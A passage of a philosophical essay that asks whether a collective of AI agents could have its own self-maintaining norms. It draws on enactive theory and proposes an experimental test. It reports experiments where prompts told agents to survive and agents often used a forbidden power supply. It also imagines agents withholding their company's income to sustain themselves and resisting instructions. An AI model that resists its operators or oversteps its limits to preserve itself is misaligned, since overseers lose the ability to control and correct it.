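The energy experiment would be the easiest to turn into a real test, because its rules are known exactly and its runs are short. The agents would need different jobs, so that each depended on the others, and a way to exchange messages and keep records. Removing the grid as a fallback would make it possible for their joint work to fail. Some copies could then receive false readings of the reserve, and others could be run without the instruction to protect their own continuity. Stronger models would also be worth including, since most of those in the energy and fishery experiments are small or inexpensive versions.

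Longer runs would also help. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform on which agent societies can run for any length of time without losing their history. It is meant for experiments that subject a society to shocks to study how the population detects them, how it recovers, and where its tipping points lie. This is close to what the test requires, but an experimenter would still have to define the collective before the first shock.

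The table compares the five experiments on each step of the test. "Partly" means that the experiment provides some relevant evidence but does not complete the step.

| Experiment | Unit defined | Limit mapped | Drift sensed | Drift corrected | Operator rules excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | No: the agents do not depend on one another | Partly: for the reserve, not for a collective | Unknown: agents see the level, but nobody falsified it | No: at best the agents slowed the decline | No: the prompt sets a goal of continuity |
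| Rehm | Partly: members share votes and laws, but each can fish alone | Partly: the game's rules fix how many the lake can feed | Partly: willingness to leave rises with scarcity | Rarely under severe scarcity | No: one added sentence can reverse the vote |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | No: four agents with separate power supplies | Partly: the program fixes each agent's limit | No: the program supplies the alarm | Rarely by sharing, often by using the forbidden supply | No: the prompt tells agents to survive |
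| Masumori and Ikegami | No: the tests concern individuals | Partly: only for each agent's energy | Partly: some agents respond to their own low energy | No: attacks save a member briefly at the group's expense | Partly: no survival goal, but wording changes the result |
| Masumori and colleagues | Partly: they recorded who talks to whom | No: the allowance removed the limit | Partly: agents track their own budgets | No: the operators covered the shortfall | No: the operators rewrote the prompts during the run |

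## What a passed test would establish

None of those populations comes close to passing, but suppose the forty agents did. They form a closed loop of work that survives the replacement of every member. When their credit runs low, they cut spending by about as much as their condition requires, but they no longer do so reliably if they receive another group's balance reports. They rewrite their spending rule if the experimenter deletes it, and revise it when the limit moves. Suppose also that no operator rule or disposition from training explains the correction.

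By Di Paolo's standard, and by Barandiaran and Egbert's, this collective has at least one intrinsic norm, because it has to keep its loop of work going or cease to exist, and it adjusts what it does according to how close it is to failing. Some critics of the enactive approach think this conclusion attributes too much purpose to a system that maintains itself, and others think it leaves out what matters most about purpose.

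### A norm that only forbids

A collective could avoid dissolution for years by doing dull work badly, and a norm of avoiding dissolution would give it no reason to do better. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, thinks that enactive norms generally have this weakness. If a system's basic value is its own persistence, states that threaten its persistence are bad, but all other states are equally good. He traces the idea to *The Embodied Mind*, in which Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the view that evolution finds optimal solutions and held that viability conditions rule some things out and leave the rest open.

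Barrett doubts that such a norm could explain creativity or enjoyment. A person can also be doing badly while in no danger of dying, and anyone who applies the enactive approach to psychiatry, as García and Barandiaran do in *Varieties of normativity and mental health* (2025), needs a way to account for this.

One reply is that adaptivity comes in degrees, and that the normative field determines which precarious states are worse and how much a system has to do about each. In the illustrative population, for example, the norm could require 20 agents to get at least 0.30 more units of compute, so it can require action as well as forbid it.

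This reply works only in the precarious region. The field is zero everywhere in the viable region, and Barrett argues that adaptivity does not remove the problem there. We could try to rank safe states by the shocks they can absorb. A population of 50 agents with a supply of 1.15 and a population of 76 with a supply of 1.4 are both safe, but the smaller one would collapse if it lost 24 agents at once, while the larger one could survive losing 58. A collective that built up reserves for this reason would be treating some safe states as better than others, but it would still value only its own persistence.

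Barrett also argues that an adaptive system, as Di Paolo defines it, aims only to restore itself, though the restoration sometimes happens to be an improvement. Suppose the forty agents are short of credit and save on checking by having builders test one another's programs, and the programs turn out better than before. On this reading the improvement is luck, because the agents were only trying to stop losing credit.

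Another reply is that a large system can contain smaller self-maintaining patterns with limits of their own. The builders' habit of testing one another's work might be dying out while the pool is full, so some states would be better or worse for the habit even though the collective was safe. Barrett grants that this enriches the theory considerably, but the norms of each smaller pattern still concern only its own persistence. Barandiaran and Rama give a more positive account, treating goals as attractors, states towards which behaviour tends. But they still ground norms in self-maintenance, so it is unclear whether a goal that made no difference to a system's survival would count.

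Barrett's objection succeeds against the claim that a pass would show that the collective values good work. An experimenter could test for that value separately by guaranteeing the agents' credit, giving the builders a worse tool, and watching whether the group restores the quality of its programs. If it did, the first explanation to consider would be training, since the models learned from people what good code looks like. Barrett suspects that positive norms conflict with a system's autonomy, and a norm acquired through training would be a clear example.

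He adds that, by Di Paolo's definition, nothing a system does in its safe region seems to count as behaviour, which is odd when applied to a well-fed bacterium swimming around. A pass is therefore evidence only about the few weeks the collective spent outside its safe region, and leaves the rest of its activity uninterpreted.

### Direction and the observer

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that enactive writers attribute too much purpose to living things. They compare the enactive approach with Maturana's original theory, which also describes living things as closed loops but gives them no goals or values. They object to the step from being a closed loop to having a purpose.

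An animal's movements affect what it senses, by way of its surroundings, and what it senses affects how it moves. Villalobos and Ward point out that this loop has no beginning or end. The environment is only one link in it, so nothing about the loop makes the other links directed at the environment. Observers see the animal as directed at its environment because they observe it from there.

Enactive writers reply that things become significant for an organism because it interacts with them and ignores others. Villalobos and Ward answer that a candle flame also depends on oxygen and doesn't react with argon, yet we don't say that it values oxygen. Tea is selective in the same way, since it absorbs material from the leaves but not from the bag.

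This is a good argument against inferring norms from a closed loop alone, but the test does not make that inference. Villalobos and Ward discuss a loop of influence, whereas the experimenter looks for a loop of dependence. The forty agents and their customers influence each other continually, but the customers are outside the loop of dependence because they would buy their programs elsewhere if the agents stopped work. The experimenter can find this out by interrupting the work.

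Second, the direction that matters is towards or away from the limit. A falling balance is moving towards it, whereas a circle has no such direction. A flame shrinks when oxygen runs short because the shortage slows the burning, but the imagined collective changes what it does while it could still carry on as before. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but explicitly set it aside, and they allow that enactive writers might justify talk of purpose on other grounds.

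The test can still separate operator rules from the collective's own rules if the experimenter calls all behaviour self-determined, as a further and more troubling argument from Maturana implies. He held that every physical system determines its own changes, and that outside events only trigger them. Pressing a button doesn't instruct a tape recorder, because what happens next depends on how the recorder is built. By the same reasoning, a prompt doesn't instruct an AI agent, so all the agent's behaviour is self-determined and the distinction between the two kinds of rule seems to disappear. But deleting a line from the prompt still stops the correction in one group and leaves it intact in another, which is the difference the test needs.

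The experimenter cannot prove that dissolution is bad. A follower of Maturana could accept every measurement and say that a process continues in some conditions and stops in others, and that an observer has called the stopping a failure. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that such descriptions leave something out, because in autonomous systems norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. In one of his examples, a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can lead millions of people to move to another country, though pushing them there would take at least a billion joules.

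The energy gap is weak evidence by itself, since a spark can also set off a forest fire. It is more impressive that the people would take different routes if somebody closed the border. Similarly, the description "the collective is protecting its loop of work" predicts that the agents will find another saving if the first one stops working. That makes the description useful, and Maturana could agree that it is useful to an observer. Further runs of the experiment would not settle whether it is also true of the collective, because that disagreement is philosophical.

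### Mistakes that the agents can recognise

A pupil learning to count may keep making a mistake that comes naturally to him. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) use this example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to distinguish the pupil's natural reaction from the correct way to continue. They think enactive writers lose this distinction when they describe a bacterium's reactions as following a norm.

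They require anyone who follows a norm to be able to realise that they have made a mistake. Otherwise, the follower can't distinguish seeming right from being right. They argue that we can't judge a two-year-old by the norm for using swear words if the child has no idea that there is something better to say. They hold that people acquire this awareness by being brought into shared practices and learning there that what seems correct sometimes isn't.

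A person can follow a rule without anyone else watching. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, because another person could in principle learn his system and catch his errors. Heras-Escribano and colleagues exclude only rules that nobody else could ever understand.

AI agents that communicate are better placed than bacteria to meet these conditions. For example, an agent that checks programs returns one with a list of faults, and the agent that built it fixes them. Another agent records that the group started saving too late last month, and newcomers read the entry. The agents' rules are in plain language, so anyone could judge whether the agents have kept to them.

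However, these are practices among the members. The collective, facing its own limit, is in much the same position as the bacterium. If it needed to be brought into a practice, it would seem to need other collectives to correct it, as a firm learns from its auditors and rivals. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that an interaction such as a conversation can become autonomous, which might give the group a standing that its members lack. But the definition, as Heras-Escribano and colleagues report it, requires the participants to be autonomous too, and a program that a company can copy and restart probably isn't.

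The members' agreement also cannot determine what is right for the collective. All forty agents might accept a floor of $300 when the loop of work cannot recover from anything below $500. Mojica argues in *The enactive naturalization of normativity* that the criteria for judging an interaction come from the self-maintaining system it belongs to, which need not be the interacting agent. A scout that spends freely at $400 would therefore be wrong by the collective's standard, even if every agent approved. Being right would then differ from seeming right, but no agent would have to be aware of the difference. Mojica also requires an individual point of view, in a sense that current AI agents may not satisfy.

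The experimenter can look for some of this awareness. Suppose the agents respond to a shortage by suspending the curators, which makes matters worse, but a customer happens to pay a large bill and the pool recovers. Agents that learn only from outcomes will suspend the curators again next time. If they record that the decision was wrong and that they were lucky, and act differently in the next shortage, they have distinguished a correct response from a fortunate one. The experimenter should give the same records to agents that have never worked together, to find out whether the group contributes anything to this distinction.

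If isolated agents do just as well, they learned to recognise such mistakes in training. It is debatable whether training on human writing counts as being brought into a practice. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) starts from society and models individuals as pre-trained actors, similar to language models, who act by predicting how a pattern continues. If that is roughly how people follow norms, AI agents can't be disqualified for working by completing patterns.

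There may also be a middle position. Danón, in *Animal Normativity*, distinguishes animals that have only a primitive normativity from those that also have robust thoughts about what ought to be done. A collective might have something like primitive normativity without such thoughts. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would object, because they think the problem already arises for the simplest agents.

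Their reason is that norms cannot rest on facts of any kind. In their view, to say that a bacterium is searching for food is to interpret and evaluate its behaviour, and no list of its movements is equivalent to that. They quote Gilbert Ryle's remark that a camera cannot separately record the skill in a skilful performance. If they are right, no correlation with the normative field could prove that the collective has a norm. The test could still help decide which collectives it makes sense to judge in this way, since a collective that detects and corrects its decline is a much better candidate than a list of jobs.

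### Who benefits

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, accepts that organisms really have purposes but thinks that theories of self-maintenance fail to explain them. A purpose has to be for somebody's good, and these theories do not identify the beneficiary. Showing that one process makes another possible isn't enough to establish a purpose, since hearts are necessary for heart attacks but causing heart attacks is not what hearts are for.

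He illustrates the problem with three kinds of molecule, A, B and C. A speeds up the production of B, B of C, and C of A. The cycle sustains itself for a while, but it is hard to say what benefits from it. The original molecules do not, since the cycle produces other molecules, and the "set" is only an abstraction. The reaction also uses up the supplies it depends on.

The difficulty is worse for a collective than for a bacterium, because more parties plausibly benefit. When the forty agents cut their research and save the pool, the loop of work continues, the agents keep running, and the company keeps its income. A bacterium's molecules have no interests that compete with the cell's, and a wild bacterium has no owner. García-Valdecasas allows that a process can also benefit outsiders, as a bee's foraging benefits flowers, so the correction could be for the sake of the collective even though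 others gain from it, but this still has to be shown.

An experimenter can do part of this by separating the interests. Suppose the group can end a shortage in any of three ways, all of which save the same amount:

| Way out of the shortage | Loop of work | Present agents | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agents one by one with cheaper ones | Continues | Stop | Keeps its income |
| Give each agent separate jobs from a queue | Ends | Continue | Keeps its income |
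| Withhold the company's share of the income | Continues | Continue | Loses income |

A single choice would be ambiguous because each option suits two of the three kinds of group, so the experimenter offers the options in pairs. A group that protects its loop of work will choose either replacement or withholding over the queue, with no consistent preference between the two. A group that protects its present agents will choose the queue over replacement. A group that serves the company will refuse to withhold income whenever there is an alternative. The experimenter would also have to vary the instructions, since a prompt could produce any of these patterns.

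García-Valdecasas could reply that this shows what the agents' choices favour, but not what makes it good for anything, which was his question. His own answer comes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics. Deacon imagines a chemical cycle like that of A, B and C, which also produces molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell encloses the cycle and stops it before it uses up its materials. If the shell breaks where materials are available, the cycle restarts and makes another shell. The cycle and the shell's assembly would each run until supplies ran out if left alone, but together they restrain each other. García-Valdecasas calls this restraint a second-order constraint, and says the whole it preserves is the beneficiary.

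An adaptive collective would resemble Deacon's capsule, which restrains a molecular cycle that would otherwise consume its supplies until they were gone. The imagined collective similarly slows down as its credit runs out. Adaptivity therefore answers the objection that self-maintaining systems destroy the conditions they need. An experimenter could also look directly for mutual restraint. For example, builders might spend the whole pool if checkers did not refuse new programs when too many were waiting, and checkers would have nothing to do if building stopped.

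It is less clear that Deacon's theory is any better at identifying who benefits. Once its shell has closed, the capsule may be inert. García-Valdecasas takes the capsule's continued integrity to be good for it, but a defender of the simpler theories could say the same of the loop of work. If integrity is enough to make the capsule a beneficiary, it should be enough for the collective too, provided the collective really is one system. If integrity isn't enough, neither Deacon's theory nor the simpler ones have yet explained what makes something a beneficiary.

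### Consciousness, moral standing and authority

Even if all these objections fail, passing the test would not show that a collective is conscious. A bacterium also regulates itself, and few people would take that as proof that it feels anything. Weber and Varela called the simplest organisms subjective, but in a sense that leaves open whether they have any experience. Stapleton and Froese pointed out a further difficulty for collectives, which is that a collective may have no unified point of view even if it acts as a unit.

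Having a norm likewise does not establish moral standing, which a thing has if we owe it consideration for its own sake. We kill bacteria with disinfectant and do not think we have wronged them. People who hold that only beings with feelings have moral standing will want evidence of feelings, and the test provides none. Those who think every living thing deserves some respect might take more interest in a pass, though they would have to decide whether a group of programs is alive.

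A collective with terrible aims could also pass. If the forty agents wrote fraudulent websites for criminals, their loop of work could be just as closed and their corrections just as prompt. The norm would then require them to keep the fraud going.

A pass also wouldn't oblige anyone else to obey the norm. A mosquito needs blood, but nobody has a duty to provide it. The company could shut the collective down without violating any standard except the collective's own. It might even have more reason to do so after a pass, because a group that finds new ways to keep itself going against its instructions will be harder to control.

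### Reading a failure

How much a failure shows depends on the step at which it happens. If the experimenter finds no loop of dependence, there is no collective for a norm to belong to and so no collective regulation to test, though individual agents might still have norms. If there is a loop, the collective may still be merely robust or have only a derived norm.

A failure to correct the drift is harder to interpret. Barandiaran distinguishes responses that are too slow, responses that do not match the need, and nonfunctional responses, which either do not happen or have no effect on viability. A response would be nonfunctional if, for example, the agents bought extra compute that none of them could use. They would have detected the shortage and acted on it, so an engineer might only have to repair their connection to it. The problem would be more serious if they bought less compute as the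 danger grew.

These categories do not measure the chance of survival. The fixed purchase of compute would strictly count as malfunctional because it never varied with need, yet it saved two of the three populations that used it.

Because Di Paolo requires adaptivity only in some circumstances, it is almost impossible to prove that the collective lacks it altogether. The test should therefore include several kinds of threat, including some that the collective has the means to counter. It should also use enough copies, because even if none of 30 copies corrects a drain, the true rate of correction could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That result would be good evidence that the collective does not reliably correct that kind of drain, but little evidence about how it would respond to a loss of curators.

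The collective's age may also matter, since a group that fails in its first month might pass after going through a few shortages. Repeating the test later would show whether it had become adaptive, provided nobody had rewritten its prompts in the meantime.
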